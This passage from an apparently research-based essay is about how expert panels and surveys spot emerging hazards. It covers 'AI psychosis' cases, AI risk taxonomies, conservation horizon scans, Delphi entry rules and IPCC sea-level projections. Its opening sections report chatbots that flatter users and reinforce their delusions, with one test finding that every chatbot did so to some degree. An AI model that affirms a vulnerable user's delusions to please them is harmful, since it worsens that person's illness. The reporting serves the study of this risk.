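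One of the later cases closely resembles his example about Al Gore. A man who had been using ChatGPT contacted several politicians with his ideas and behaved more and more erratically, until he agreed to enter a psychiatric ward. Staff there gave him benzodiazepines against his will. His mania and delusions faded after he left, and seven months later he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

Østergaard's case doesn't show how often lone warnings turn out to be right, because warnings that gain support, as his did, are easier to find. If another psychiatrist published a guess in 2023 that came to nothing, nobody had much reason to write about it two years later.

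### Do chatbots cause psychosis?

Doctors use "AI psychosis" for several situations. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) describes four roles a chatbot might play. It might set off symptoms in someone who had none, make early symptoms worse, help a person build a harmful story over many conversations, or only be the subject of the delusion. In that last case, the person might have become equally ill without the chatbot. Delusions often involve the technology of the day. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026) mentions patients who felt that social media platforms or smartphones were reading their thoughts.

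Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, provisionally propose a mechanism in which a vulnerable person intensively uses a chatbot that tends to agree with its users (sycophancy) and make things up (hallucination). This differs from Østergaard's original explanation, in which the main problem was the tension between what users feel and what they know, because a chatbot that always agreed would be dangerous even if nobody mistook it for a person.

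By 2026, there was much more theory than data on AI psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the subject, six of them conceptual. In the seventh, Yeung and colleagues tested chatbots on simulated users who expressed increasingly delusional thoughts. Every chatbot reinforced the delusions to some degree, and they were especially likely to do so when the user only hinted at them. This is good evidence of how chatbots respond, but the test involved no patients, so it can't show how such replies affect real people.

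Even the number of cases is hard to establish. A table in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) lists a letter by experts as "Case 21" and a review of other research as "Case 22", so counting its rows would overestimate how many patients doctors had described. The letter, *Do generative AI chatbots increase psychosis risk?* by Keshavan, Torous and Yassin (2026), still treats the question in its title as open.

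Genuine case reports can't establish whether chatbots cause psychosis either. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. That would be 20,000 of every 100 million chatbot users. If a tenth of them discussed their delusions with a chatbot, doctors could see 2,000 apparent cases of AI psychosis a year even if chatbots had caused none. But if chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, they would cause 2,000 extra episodes a year, and a doctor treating one of those patients couldn't tell that episode from one that would have happened anyway.

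The delusions of the man who wrote to politicians may have grown out of his conversations with ChatGPT, or he may have talked to it so much because he was becoming manic. His recovery doesn't show which explanation is right, because he had received medication and manic episodes often end on their own. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow a large group of people, record their chatbot use before anyone fell ill, and compare heavy users with similar people who rarely used chatbots. The viewpoint *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (2025) therefore uses the term only as a description and makes no causal claims.

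Company figures have the same weakness. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. That would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. The estimate suggests that a company has good reason to decide how its chatbot should answer such people, but it doesn't show how many of them would have been well without ChatGPT.

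Lawmakers have acted mainly on a related danger, suicide. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users that they are talking to an AI system if a reasonable person might think otherwise. This notice would do little about the mechanism Østergaard proposed, since the users he had in mind already know the chatbot is a machine.

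Sim's *AI-Associated Delusions and the Dark Side of Chatbots* describes a paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that weighs these dangers against the companionship and therapeutic conversation chatbots offer people with mental illness. If these benefits are real, keeping everyone at risk of psychosis away from chatbots could also do harm.

### The closest category on each list

DeepMind's taxonomy of language model risks, by Weidinger and colleagues, dates from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. Its closest category to chatbot-linked delusions is anthropomorphism, or seeing human qualities in something that isn't human. According to Slattery and colleagues' summary, users of chatbots with convincing language may "invest undue confidence in their capabilities". They may then follow a chatbot's advice too readily or share too much personal information. Østergaard's account also begins with the impression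 of talking to a person, but the harm is different, because his imagined user with delusions of being spied on doesn't trust the chatbot at all.

The closest category to chatbot-linked delusions in the first AI Risk Repository, from August 2024, is "overreliance and unsafe use". Its definition begins with users "anthropomorphizing, trusting, or relying on AI systems", which leads to "emotional or material dependence". Slattery and colleagues give the example of someone in a mental health crisis who asks a chatbot for psychotherapy and receives insensitive or destructive advice. But that person is already in crisis when the conversation starts, and the advice is harsh, whereas a chatbot that reinforces a delusion may be warm and encouraging.

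Other parts of the hazard appear elsewhere in the same document. Under "false or misleading information", Slattery and colleagues mention training that makes a model sycophantic, and they list mental health among the areas where inaccurate answers can do serious damage. Under "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality", they describe people who see only what matches their existing beliefs, but they are writing about news, politics and groups that can no longer agree on the facts, not about one person who loses touch with reality. None of the definitions mentions delusions or psychosis, though a reader could assemble Østergaard's hazard from these pieces.

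The interim International AI Safety Report of May 2024, written by a group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, has a category called "risks from product functionality issues". It concerns people who misunderstand what an AI system can do and rely on it too much. This category matches the hazard less closely than the repository's does, because a person can understand what a chatbot can do and still believe that it is sending them secret messages.

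Weidinger and colleagues left out this hazard because they wrote before the warning, and the repository team missed it because they didn't collect editorials. In early 2024, there were also hardly any cases to cite. We know of no panel that considered this hazard and voted it down, and the lists had no separate entry for it that an expert could have rated, so its absence isn't evidence that experts rejected it.

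### One hazard under five headings

The cases were in the news by the autumn of 2025, when the 272 experts rated the repository's 24 risks. Some of the comments in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* mention delusions, suicide or related problems, but the experts made those comments under different headings.

| What the expert mentioned | Where it appears | Experts who claimed knowledge of that risk |
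|---|---|---|
| "LLM psychosis" | False or misleading information | 71 |
| Sycophancy, as one of several failures of current systems | Lack of capability or robustness | 127 |
| The suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT | Competitive dynamics | 68 |
| Suicides linked to using AI every day as a companion or therapist | Loss of human agency and autonomy | 127 |
| People who treat AI systems as conscious and form emotional bonds with them | AI welfare and rights | 48 |

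The first two rows come from a single comment. The expert listed "LLM psychosis" with deepfakes under false information, and worried about its effect on collective decisions in a democracy. A few lines later, the same expert listed sycophancy among the failures of deployed systems, without connecting it to psychosis. The expert had mentioned both the harm and a likely cause, but the taxonomy put them in separate categories.

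The expert who wrote about the 16-year-old chose competitive dynamics because companies that compete for attention have a reason to make chatbots say whatever keeps users talking. The expert who linked suicides to daily use blamed "overreliance", but in a comment on human agency. Overreliance is probably the closest category, but none of its five published comments mentions delusions or suicide. One is about lawyers who used invented material in court.

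Each expert had a sensible reason for their choice. Competition may well be why a chatbot flatters its users, and a delusion is a false belief. A hazard with several causes and effects can reasonably go under several headings, but when experts put it under different ones, the results give no total for the hazard.

Of these comments, we think only the one on "LLM psychosis" clearly refers to Østergaard's hazard. Suicide is a different hazard from psychosis, and the comment about the 16-year-old doesn't suggest that he had delusions. The two hazards may also need different safeguards, because a program can probably detect a plain statement about suicide more easily than the hints of delusion that Yeung and colleagues tested. But several of the comments describe a vulnerable person having long conversations with a chatbot designed to please. A heading such as "psychological harm from conversations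 with chatbots" would have grouped these comments, and the panel could then have debated how much they have in common.

Scattering one hazard across several headings can change a ranking considerably. Among the experts' greatest worries, disinformation came third with 22.1%. Suppose another 22% had been thinking mainly of psychological harm from chatbots. If the results had listed that harm separately, it would have come fourth, just behind disinformation. If those answers had been divided equally among five headings, they would have added about 4.4 percentage points to each, and readers could not have detected the shared concern.

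A hazard can also fail a rule that requires several people to mention it if their comments are scattered across categories. If two members must name a hazard before it joins the list, and one describes it under false information and the other under competitive dynamics, organisers who read the comments category by category will count only one mention in each. Saeri and colleagues looked for shared patterns in the comments on each risk, so they could have missed a worry that five people shared but raised under five different risks.

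A scattered hazard is also less likely to get its own subdomain, which multi-agent risks did get. Cases of AI psychosis fit several existing subdomains fairly well, so someone can always classify them. The repository team therefore never sees a group of unclassified cases that would show a subdomain is missing.

The heading that delusions are filed under also affects the remedy. A company that files them under false information might try to make its chatbot more accurate, and a company that files them under overreliance might add a warning not to trust the chatbot. Neither company would necessarily train the chatbot to notice when a user who hasn't slept for three days believes he has a mission to save the planet.

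The severity scale made the hazard harder to judge under any heading. Saeri and colleagues wanted a scale that could cover physical, financial, psychological and societal harm, but none of its ten columns is about mental health. A death is easy to place, because one to 99 casualties count as "substantial" harm. People had already died, so the expert on competitive dynamics gave no probability to minor harm. The harm to someone who spends a month in a psychiatric ward and recovers fits best under "moderate to severe injuries", which the scale classes as minor.

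Saeri and colleagues kept the categories broad because finer ones would have made an already long survey unmanageable. That is a fair reason not to list every hazard separately, but organisers don't need a longer survey to find comments about one hazard that are scattered across categories. They could give each comment several labels instead of one, or search all the comments for words such as "psychosis", "delusion" and "suicide". They would then need to count the people who raised the hazard under any heading and ask them whether they meant the same thing.

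## Open first rounds and second chances in horizon scans and health research

In his 2006 State of the Union address, President George Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservation scientists had not discussed how this might harm the environment, and the possible damage became clear only much later. In *Conservation issues on the horizon*, Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) write that their field could perhaps have foreseen the problem if anybody had been looking for it.

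William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, has led an annual horizon scan, a structured search for emerging issues, since 2009. His scans start with an open first round, so members can submit an issue under its own name even if it fits no existing heading, or fits five of them as the chatbot delusions did. Members also get a chance to keep an issue that the group is about to drop.

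### From 96 submissions to 15 published issues

*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes each step of the 17th scan. The panel's 26 members were scientists, practitioners and policymakers. Each submitted two to five issues that might affect wildlife in the next five to ten years and that few conservationists knew about. Members also asked their contacts for ideas, and the organisers estimate that the panel consulted about 700 people.

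The panel submitted 96 issues. The organisers set aside six about recent shifts in funding, which they considered outside the scan's scope, and merged two pairs of similar issues, leaving 88.

Each member privately scored all 88 issues from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and likely impact. The organisers sent out the list in three different orders so that tired readers wouldn't all skim the same issues. They then converted the scores to ranks and shortlisted the top 37.

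The shortlist changed several times before the panel met. The organisers merged another pair of issues and replaced two more, one that raised ethical concerns and one that an earlier scan had covered. Three others were too well known, because more than 55% of the members had heard of them. But any member could propose keeping a well-known issue, or one ranked below 37th, if it seemed important enough. The panel kept one issue this way, which brought the shortlist to 35. Sutherland and colleagues don't say whether this issue was too well known or ranked too low, or how many members had to support keeping it.

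Each member then examined four or five shortlisted issues that someone else had submitted. At a workshop in September 2025, members discussed every issue and scored it again. The organisers published the 15 issues with the highest median ranks.

Two panels on bioengineering have used much the same procedure. The panel for *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) had members from the UK and the US. The panel for *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) was larger and had members from 13 countries.

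| Scan | Members | Issues on the long list | Issues discussed | Issues published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation, 2026 | 26 | 88 | 35 | 15 |
| Bioengineering, 2017 | 27 | 70 | 34 | 20 |
| Bioengineering, 2020 | 38 | 83 | 41 | 20 |

The number of published issues seems to be a quota. Sutherland, Bennett and colleagues also reduced 96 topics to 15 in the 15th annual conservation scan. Under a quota, an issue has to rank above the others, but it doesn't need 75% of the panel to call it serious. The hazard raised by the court interpreter would do badly in an ordinary Delphi study because 29 of the 30 members have never come across it, but in a horizon scan their unfamiliarity would help it, as long as she could convince them that the harm was plausible.

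The published issues are often specific. One in the 2026 scan is the plastic fibre-optic cable that military drones trail in Ukraine. Each drone typically leaves 5 to 20 km of it, and the tangled layers can kill birds and other animals. Another is that weight-loss drugs might slow the spread of pasture if millions of users eat less beef. A ready-made list of threats to wildlife would probably include pollution and farming, but those entries would not have brought these issues to mind.

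### What the rescue rule can and cannot do

The first round of scoring in a horizon scan is crude. Members of the bioengineering panel scored 70 short summaries, many of them on subjects outside their own field, and this round eliminated about half of the issues.

Wintle and colleagues' figures show weak agreement between members' first scores, although they describe it as substantial. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.150. The median correlation between two members' rankings was 0.112. Agreement was still far above chance, and averaging across members makes the panel's ranking more reliable. If *n* members have an average correlation of *r*, the averages of two such panels should correlate at about *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The analysis covers 210 pairs of members, which implies 21 people, so the two panels' averages should correlate at about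 0.7. A second panel of the same kind would have produced a broadly similar ranking, but an issue ranked 40th by one panel could easily have been ranked 30th by the other.

Luck partly decides the order of issues near the cutoff, so it makes sense to let members restore an issue that fell just below it. The bioengineering panel restored two issues this way and added another later, so three of the 34 issues on its shortlist were second chances. Wintle and colleagues don't say, in describing their procedure, whether any of the three reached the final 20. Sutherland and colleagues don't report what became of their one rescued issue either. The published figures show that the rule adds only one to three discussions, but they don't show that it has ever saved an important issue. Organisers could settle this by marking the rescued issues in their results.

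The rule matters more when organisers use medians. Sutherland and Ockendon explain that the conservation scan switched from means to medians to reduce bias. A median stops a member from lifting a favourite issue by giving it 1,000 points, even when that member has good reason to. Wintle and colleagues instead averaged standardised scores, which measure how far each score lies from that member's own average. This keeps some of the influence of one member's strong preference, though with 27 members the effect is small.

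A rescued issue still needs support in the second vote from the same colleagues who ranked it low, but the group investigates and discusses it first. In the bioengineering scan, each shortlisted issue went to two or three members who were generally neither experts on it nor the person who had submitted it. They were asked to gather evidence on whether it was plausible, new and important, but were not asked to argue against it. At the workshop, they could discuss it with the submitter and anyone else who knew the subject.

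This step addresses a problem seen in the experiments on group discussion, where a fact known to only one person had little influence, perhaps because nobody else could confirm it. Two colleagues assigned to the interpreter's hazard could ask other interpreters whether they had seen it too, or read transcripts of hearings. If they found nothing, the panel would have a better reason for dropping the hazard than its own unfamiliarity with it.

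### How the warnings of 2009 turned out

An open procedure lets in more false alarms. Some of the best evidence on how many comes from *Ten years on*, in which Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) traced each of the 15 issues from the first conservation scan through the scientific literature and the news.

Five of the 15 issues, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat, and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged. The false alarm rate is 20% if only those three count as false alarms, and 27% if the issue with low effects also counts. Because there were only 15 issues, the 95% interval around the 20% is wide, from about 4% to 48%. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of a different long-term Delphi study, on developments in health, which found that 14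 of 18 predictions had been accurate.

The conservation scan did far better than the imagined panel of thirty that reported every private worry, because the scan filtered submissions without excluding issues that only one person had raised.

The figures probably overstate the scan's success somewhat. Sutherland helped to judge his own scan, and attention in journals and newspapers is only a rough measure of harm. Publishing the scan may also have drawn attention to an issue. In the blog post of the same year, Sutherland and Ockendon write that almost all the 2009 issues have since grown in importance, which is generous because three of them never emerged.

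The 2026 scan includes a similar look back at 2016, which shows how hard it can be to judge whether a warning was right. The 2016 panel had warned that melting sea ice might open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. In 2021 an international agreement took effect, banning such fishing for at least 16 years. This would be a false alarm in a simple count of hazards that came true, although it looks more like a warning that governments heeded in time.

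The 2016 panel also listed artificial superintelligence, and Sutherland and colleagues include its rapid development among the highlights of the 2026 scan. But their evidence is that conservationists now use AI to identify species, process recordings and draw maps. They worry that money will move to large organisations that can do this work remotely, and that local knowledge will be lost. These are reasonable concerns about ordinary AI systems, but identifying species doesn't require superintelligence. A broadly worded issue is easier to count as a success because many different events seem to confirm it.

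In the 2019 review, Sutherland and colleagues also checked whether conservation organisations had acted on the warnings. The share of organisations working on an issue rose for nine of the 15 issues and fell for six. Eleven issues had at least moderate effects, so at least two of those must have lost attention from the organisations as the issues became important.

The review's figures don't measure misses, because they cover only the issues that the first scan published. A panel that published 15 safe choices could have a low rate of false alarms and still miss a problem like biofuels. Suppose the first scan rejected about 80 issues, as the 2026 scan did, and one in 20 of them later became as important as microplastics. The panel would have discarded four such issues, almost as many as the five it found. The organisers could check this by giving the rejected issues from 2009 to judges who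 don't know which ones the panel published. The biofuels problem suggests also checking for issues that nobody submitted, but researchers would have to start from later environmental problems and work backwards.

False alarms cost the organisers little. Sutherland and Ockendon put the total annual budget at £9,000, or £600 per published issue. If the first scan cost about the same per issue, its three issues that never emerged cost about £1,800. This excludes members' time and anything other people spent preparing for problems that didn't arrive. A government that banned an AI product because of a mistaken warning could do much more damage, so the first response to an unusual issue should be to investigate it, which costs little if the warning is wrong.

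### One new item from 145 experts

In health research, organisers often start with a list prepared in advance and let panel members suggest additions. They then need an entry rule for deciding which suggestions to add.

Ng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)*, sought agreement on what authors should report when they study publications and citations. They used a method recommended by the EQUATOR Network, which promotes better reporting of health research. Their list had 32 items, 31 from published recommendations and one from the study's steering committee. In the first round, 145 people rated at least one item, and the form had an open question for anything the list had missed. An item needed 80% of its ratings in the top third of a nine-point scale.

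Twenty-four of the 32 items passed immediately. Two researchers sorted the suggestions into themes, and the team refined the results into one new item, a statement on whether authors share their data and code. The eight undecided items and the new one went to a meeting in Berlin, where 16 participants split one item in two and accepted five of the resulting ten.

After the vote, the team found that the statement on sharing overlapped with an existing item on the availability of data, and merged the two. The final guideline has 28 items. The open question therefore changed the wording of one item but apparently didn't add a new one.

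One explanation is that the original list was nearly complete, which is plausible after a review of 23 earlier studies. The other is that reading 32 items made it harder to think of a 33rd, as the fault tree experiments would suggest. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have needed a group that answered the open question before seeing the list.

Small numbers of comments had little influence elsewhere in the study too. The team read every comment on the existing items but didn't formally analyse those on items with fewer than three dissimilar comments. When 12 people later tested the guideline, the team couldn't adopt most of their suggestions, either because too few people supported the change or because the panel had already settled the item.

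These rules suit a reporting guideline. If a piece of information is essential in every study of citations, many of the 145 specialists should know about it, so an item that only one of them thinks of is probably not essential. A hazard, however, can be serious even if only one specialist has noticed it.

### The arithmetic of asking for two names

A common entry rule requires two members to make the same suggestion. This makes it very hard to add a hazard that few people know about, even though the rule looks like a mild safeguard against eccentric ideas.

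Suppose 2% of experts know of a hazard, and everyone who knows of it writes it down. The chance that at least one member of a 30-person panel names it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. The chance that exactly one does is 30 × 0.02 × 0.98²⁹, or about 33%, which leaves 12% for two or more. Requiring at least two members to name the hazard therefore cuts its chance of entering the list by almost three quarters.

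| Panel size | At least one member names the hazard | At least two members name it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 12% |
| 60 | 70% | 34% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |
| 145 | 95% | 79% |
| 272 | 99.6% | 97% |

A panel needs about 76 members under the two-name rule to match what 30 members achieve without it. The figures in the table hold only if everyone who knows of the hazard thinks of it while filling in the form. If only half do, the 45% for a panel of 30 falls to 26%, and the 12% under the two-name rule falls to less than 4%. Anything that makes a hazard harder to remember, such as a printed list, causes a proportionally larger drop when two people have to remember it.

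In the 2026 conservation scan, the organisers found two pairs of similar issues before the first vote and a third pair after it, so only three of the 87 different issues had come from two members. If the organisers had required each issue to come from at least two members, they would have discarded the other 84 before anyone scored them and could have published at most three of their 15 issues.

This overstates the case a little, because the scan asked for issues that few people knew about, and several contacts may have suggested the same issue to one member. But a panel looking for new AI hazards would also ask for little-known issues. Its organisers could accept every suggestion that is clear and within scope, and let members filter the suggestions after reading them.

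### Larger panels and more varied ones

The calculation assumes that every expert has the same 2% chance of knowing about the hazard, but knowledge tends to cluster by field. Suppose one in five court interpreters has noticed that smooth translations count against asylum seekers, and no AI researcher has. A panel of 272 AI researchers then has no chance of naming the hazard. A panel of 30 that includes five interpreters has a 67% chance, or 26% if at least two members must name it. Once a panel has a few dozen members from one field, adding someone from a different field probably helps more than adding another from the same one.

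Members can also bring in what other people know. Outsiders supplied five of the 15 issues that the 2026 conservation scan published, including the drone cables and the weight-loss drugs. If one expert in 500 knows of an issue, a panel of 26 has a 5% chance of including such a person, while a group of 700 has a 75% chance. The real gain is smaller, since many contacts won't reply and friends of panel members often know the same things. Asking contacts still takes little effort, and before the first round, organisers of an AI study could ask each member to question ten people who use AI at work.

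Evidence on whether membership changes the results is mixed. In the 2019 review, Sutherland and colleagues found little evidence that members' expertise was related to the topics identified in ten years of scans. The 2017 bioengineering panel had more expertise in food, farming and the environment than in medicine, yet its final list leaned towards health. Both findings suggest that members don't simply promote their own subjects.

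The 2020 bioengineering list differed substantially from the 2017 list, though some topics, such as gene drives and replacement organs, appeared in both. Half of the 38 panel members were new, and the panel was more international and had a larger share of social scientists. But Kemp and colleagues had also widened their definition of bioengineering, and three years of research had passed, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the new members.

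Recruitment is harder than the arithmetic implies. Sutherland and Ockendon report that they have particularly struggled to find people with a good grasp of a wide range of new technologies. Kemp and colleagues admit that industry, local communities and policymakers were under-represented on their panel. Organizers of an AI panel would find technologists more easily, but they would probably have more trouble finding people who have seen AI go wrong in a courtroom or a clinic.

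### Vague issues and uneven wording

When members write their own items, some items are much broader than others, which distorts the vote. Wintle and colleagues observed that a broad issue such as "regulation of bioengineering" typically scores higher than a specific one because it includes so many smaller issues. But a broad issue gives a policymaker little information, and most people have already heard of it. Sutherland and Ockendon likewise found that specific issues, such as lionfish invading the Atlantic, work best in a scan.

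The bioengineering organisers tried to prevent the problem by sending members one topic written at five levels of detail. The levels ranged from research that people could use for both good and harm to a single symposium about pausing experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The organisers asked members to aim for the middle level, which was the changing regulation of such experiments.

The same guidance would work for AI. "AI in the courts" is too broad to investigate, and a single asylum hearing in March is too narrow to matter to most readers. "Translation software makes honest testimony sound rehearsed" names a cause and a harm, and is specific enough that two colleagues could look into it.

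### Is the workload too heavy?

Each member of the 2026 conservation scan gave 123 scores, 88 in the first round and 35 in the second. In the study of 24 AI risks, an expert who rated eight risks in full gave 224 ratings, not counting the questions on severity. Judged by the number of ratings, an open round need not be more work for members than a long questionnaire about a fixed list.

The comparison leaves out the reading, the research on four or five issues, and a day's workshop. It also depends on the size of the panel. If 272 members each submitted four issues, the organisers would have more than 1,000 and couldn't ask anyone to score them all. They could split the members into ten groups of about 27, have each group run its own scan, and then combine the ten shortlists. An issue that one group overlooked could still reach another group's shortlist.

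Submissions are also becoming easier to produce. While preparing for the 2026 workshop, the organisers found that someone had used generative AI to write two of the issues. They kept both but examined them more closely, and neither reached the final 15. If members can generate 20 plausible hazards in a minute, organisers will need to limit how many each person submits, as the scans already do, and ask how the person knows about each one.

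### Who decides what is similar and what is in scope

Organisers of an open round still have to merge duplicates, and they can lose a hazard in doing so, just as they can with a seeded list. At the end of its workshop in November 2016, the first bioengineering panel treated one of its top 20 issues as an example of another and merged them, which made room for the issue ranked 21st. The decision may well have been right, but the merged issue is no longer listed separately in the results.

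The scans have some protection against bad merging, because members who can read the original summaries can object if a merger changes the meaning. After the first round of scoring, the organisers of that scan combined two pairs of issues in response to members' feedback, and split another issue in two because it described two distinct innovations. An AI panel could go further and require both submitters to consent before their issues are merged.

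Decisions about scope can be just as important. The first bioengineering panel ranked "brain–machine interfaces" among its top 20 issues, but voted to remove them from its final list because they didn't count as biological engineering under the organisers' definition. In 2020, under a wider definition, Kemp and colleagues published a closely related issue, electronic probes that mimic neurons and might one day add new senses, and noted that the earlier definition would not have covered it. Part of the delay may reflect new research, since all the work behind the 2020 issue was less than three years old. AI hazards that involve courts, psychiatry or farming could easily fall outside a scope written by computer scientists.

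Horizon scans also deliberately leave out well-known hazards. Wintle and colleagues stress that some issues missed their final list for this reason but were no less important, such as the danger from a small group of malicious people with growing access to resources. A government that relied only on horizon scans would learn about drone cables but might not learn about climate change. The scans therefore can't replace a list such as the AI Risk Repository, but organisers could run a scan first and then ask the same panel to rate the standard list along with its own findings.

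## Recording dissent in scientific assessments: ice sheets at the IPCC and the AI safety reports

Governments also learn about hazards from scientific assessments, in which a group of experts summarizes the published research. The experts have to agree on a text rather than rate a list. When they can't agree on how bad a hazard might be, it is easiest for them to leave out the estimate.

The best documented example concerns the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected a range for sea level rise this century that left out the process that most worried some ice researchers.

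### What the range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres left out

The IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, compared with the last two decades of the 20th century. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, reproduces the table from the summary for policymakers, where the figures appear under the heading "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

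Ice sheets shrink when they melt and when their glaciers slide faster into the sea. Some glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had recently sped up when the IPCC (2007) published its assessment. No models yet covered key processes behind large, rapid changes of this kind, and the IPCC listed this among its main uncertainties.

The range did include some of the recent acceleration. The IPCC estimated that the acceleration was adding about 0.32 millimetres a year to sea level and assumed that this would continue unchanged, adding 3.5 centimetres over 110 years. It also estimated that the projected rise would be 2 centimetres smaller if the acceleration was temporary, and that the top of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if the loss of ice grew in step with global temperature.

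The IPCC emphasised in a figure caption that it couldn't assess the likelihood of these three alternatives, yet it included one in the headline range and left out the other two. The upward correction it left out was five to ten times as large as the downward one.

They did warn readers. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* quotes their statement that "larger values cannot be excluded" and that they understood the ice too poorly to give an upper bound. So 0.59 metres was the highest rise the models could calculate, and the actual rise could be larger.

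Many readers took it for an upper bound anyway. The range in the previous report, from 2001, had reached 0.88 metres, and RealClimate describes newspaper articles claiming that the IPCC had cut its projection to 0.59 metres, or even to 0.43. The two ranges covered different periods and processes. Adding the 20 centimetres for faster ice loss would have raised the top of the new range to 0.79 metres and removed about two thirds of the apparent cut.

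### Did the search for consensus cause the omission?

In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues blamed the IPCC's emphasis on agreement. Michael Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several IPCC reports, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Climate Scientist Questions Consensus Process*.

Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that a group aiming for consensus concentrates on the outcome it expects and expresses it as a number, which policymakers then anchor on. The more extreme possibilities, which the group could not agree on, are overlooked. They accepted that consensus had once been valuable, because governments first needed to know that climate science was credible. But they thought that by 2007 governments had more to gain from a full account of the uncertainty.

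Susan Solomon, who co-chaired the IPCC group responsible for the 2007 report on climate science, replied in the journal *Science* with several of the report's authors. In the opening of their letter, reproduced in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), they call some of the article's statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the danger.

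The 2007 report partly supports this defence. The table's heading stated the exclusion, and the report included the figure for faster ice loss. The authors had no model that could justify an upper bound, and a made-up number might have misled people more than no number. But the defence doesn't explain why the headline range assumed unchanged ice loss when the authors couldn't judge the likelihood of that either. They could have added a second row to the table, with the same warning, for ice loss that grows with temperature.

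Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed people involved and studied the IPCC's documents (abstract reprinted in Curry 2012, *On the rapid disintegration of projections*). They found that the IPCC had reached a consensus on West Antarctica in its 2001 report, but that it broke down before the next one. They attribute the failure to produce a new projection partly to new evidence and partly to how the IPCC selected its authors and organised their work. The study isn't independent, because Oppenheimer was a party to the original dispute, but its explanation is compatible with both sides' positions. The science had become less certain, and the writing group had no good way to report an uncertainty that its members couldn't reduce to one range.

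*Scientific Consensus-Seeking*, a chapter on the IPCC's methods, contrasts two objections to consensus. Oppenheimer complains that the search for agreement distracts from uncertainty, while the philosophers Beatty and Moore argue that it masks legitimate disagreement. The 2007 text is open to the second objection even if Solomon and her colleagues were right about the first. Its statement that larger values are possible shows that the group was unsure, but not whether one author or half of them expected the ice to move much faster, or why.

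The glaciologist John Mercer had raised the hazard almost 30 years earlier, warning in 1978 that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen (2007), a prominent climate scientist, recalls that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, although it wasn't obvious who was right. He suspects that caution also helped researchers to get funding. Hansen offers only his recollection, without data, but he describes a pressure that the anonymous questionnaires of a Delphi study would partly relieve. A scientist risks her reputation much more by signing an alarming estimate that turns out to be wrong than by signing a reassuring one.

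### A separate line for the worst case

In its 2021 report, the IPCC stated the extreme outcome separately from the main range, so it no longer had to choose between including it there and leaving it out. For a future with very high emissions, the IPCC projected a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, compared with the average for 1995 to 2014. In IPCC usage, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The IPCC added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150. It gave these figures "low confidence" because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave.

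The IPCC calls this a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome, meaning one whose probability is low or not well known but which could do great damage to society or nature. On the chart in the summary for policymakers, the IPCC plots the extreme case as a separate dashed line and states in the caption that the line is not part of the likely range.

The higher figures are based partly on a computer model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight, a process glaciologists still dispute. They are also based on a survey in which experts estimated the probability of different amounts of ice loss. A panel that required 75% agreement might have rejected both the model and the survey.

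A separate line keeps such a view visible without giving it the same weight as the main projection. Suppose 95% of experts expect a rise of 0.8 metres and 5% expect 2 metres. The average is 0.86 metres, which almost hides the minority's view. Giving both groups equal weight would produce an average of 1.4 metres, which nobody expects. With two separate figures, an engineer designing a beach path can plan for 0.8 metres, and an engineer designing a city's flood barrier can check what would happen at 2 metres. The sensible response to the minority's figure depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which differs from one reader to another.

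The term "low-likelihood" is less successful, because it suggests that experts have judged the outcome improbable, while the definition also covers outcomes whose probability they don't know. A minister who sees only the label may dismiss a danger that nobody has been able to assess. Readers may also anchor on the second figure, as they did on the first, and treat 2 metres as the new upper bound.

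An AI assessment could use the same layout, with the main estimate for a hazard followed by a separate entry giving the minority's estimate, the mechanism behind it and the evidence that would settle the disagreement. The mechanism and the evidence would be especially useful for AI, where often no model can produce a figure like 2 metres.

### Who decides what goes into the International AI Safety Report

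The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent in AI safety to the IPCC's assessments. Governments agreed to support it at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, and Britain asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

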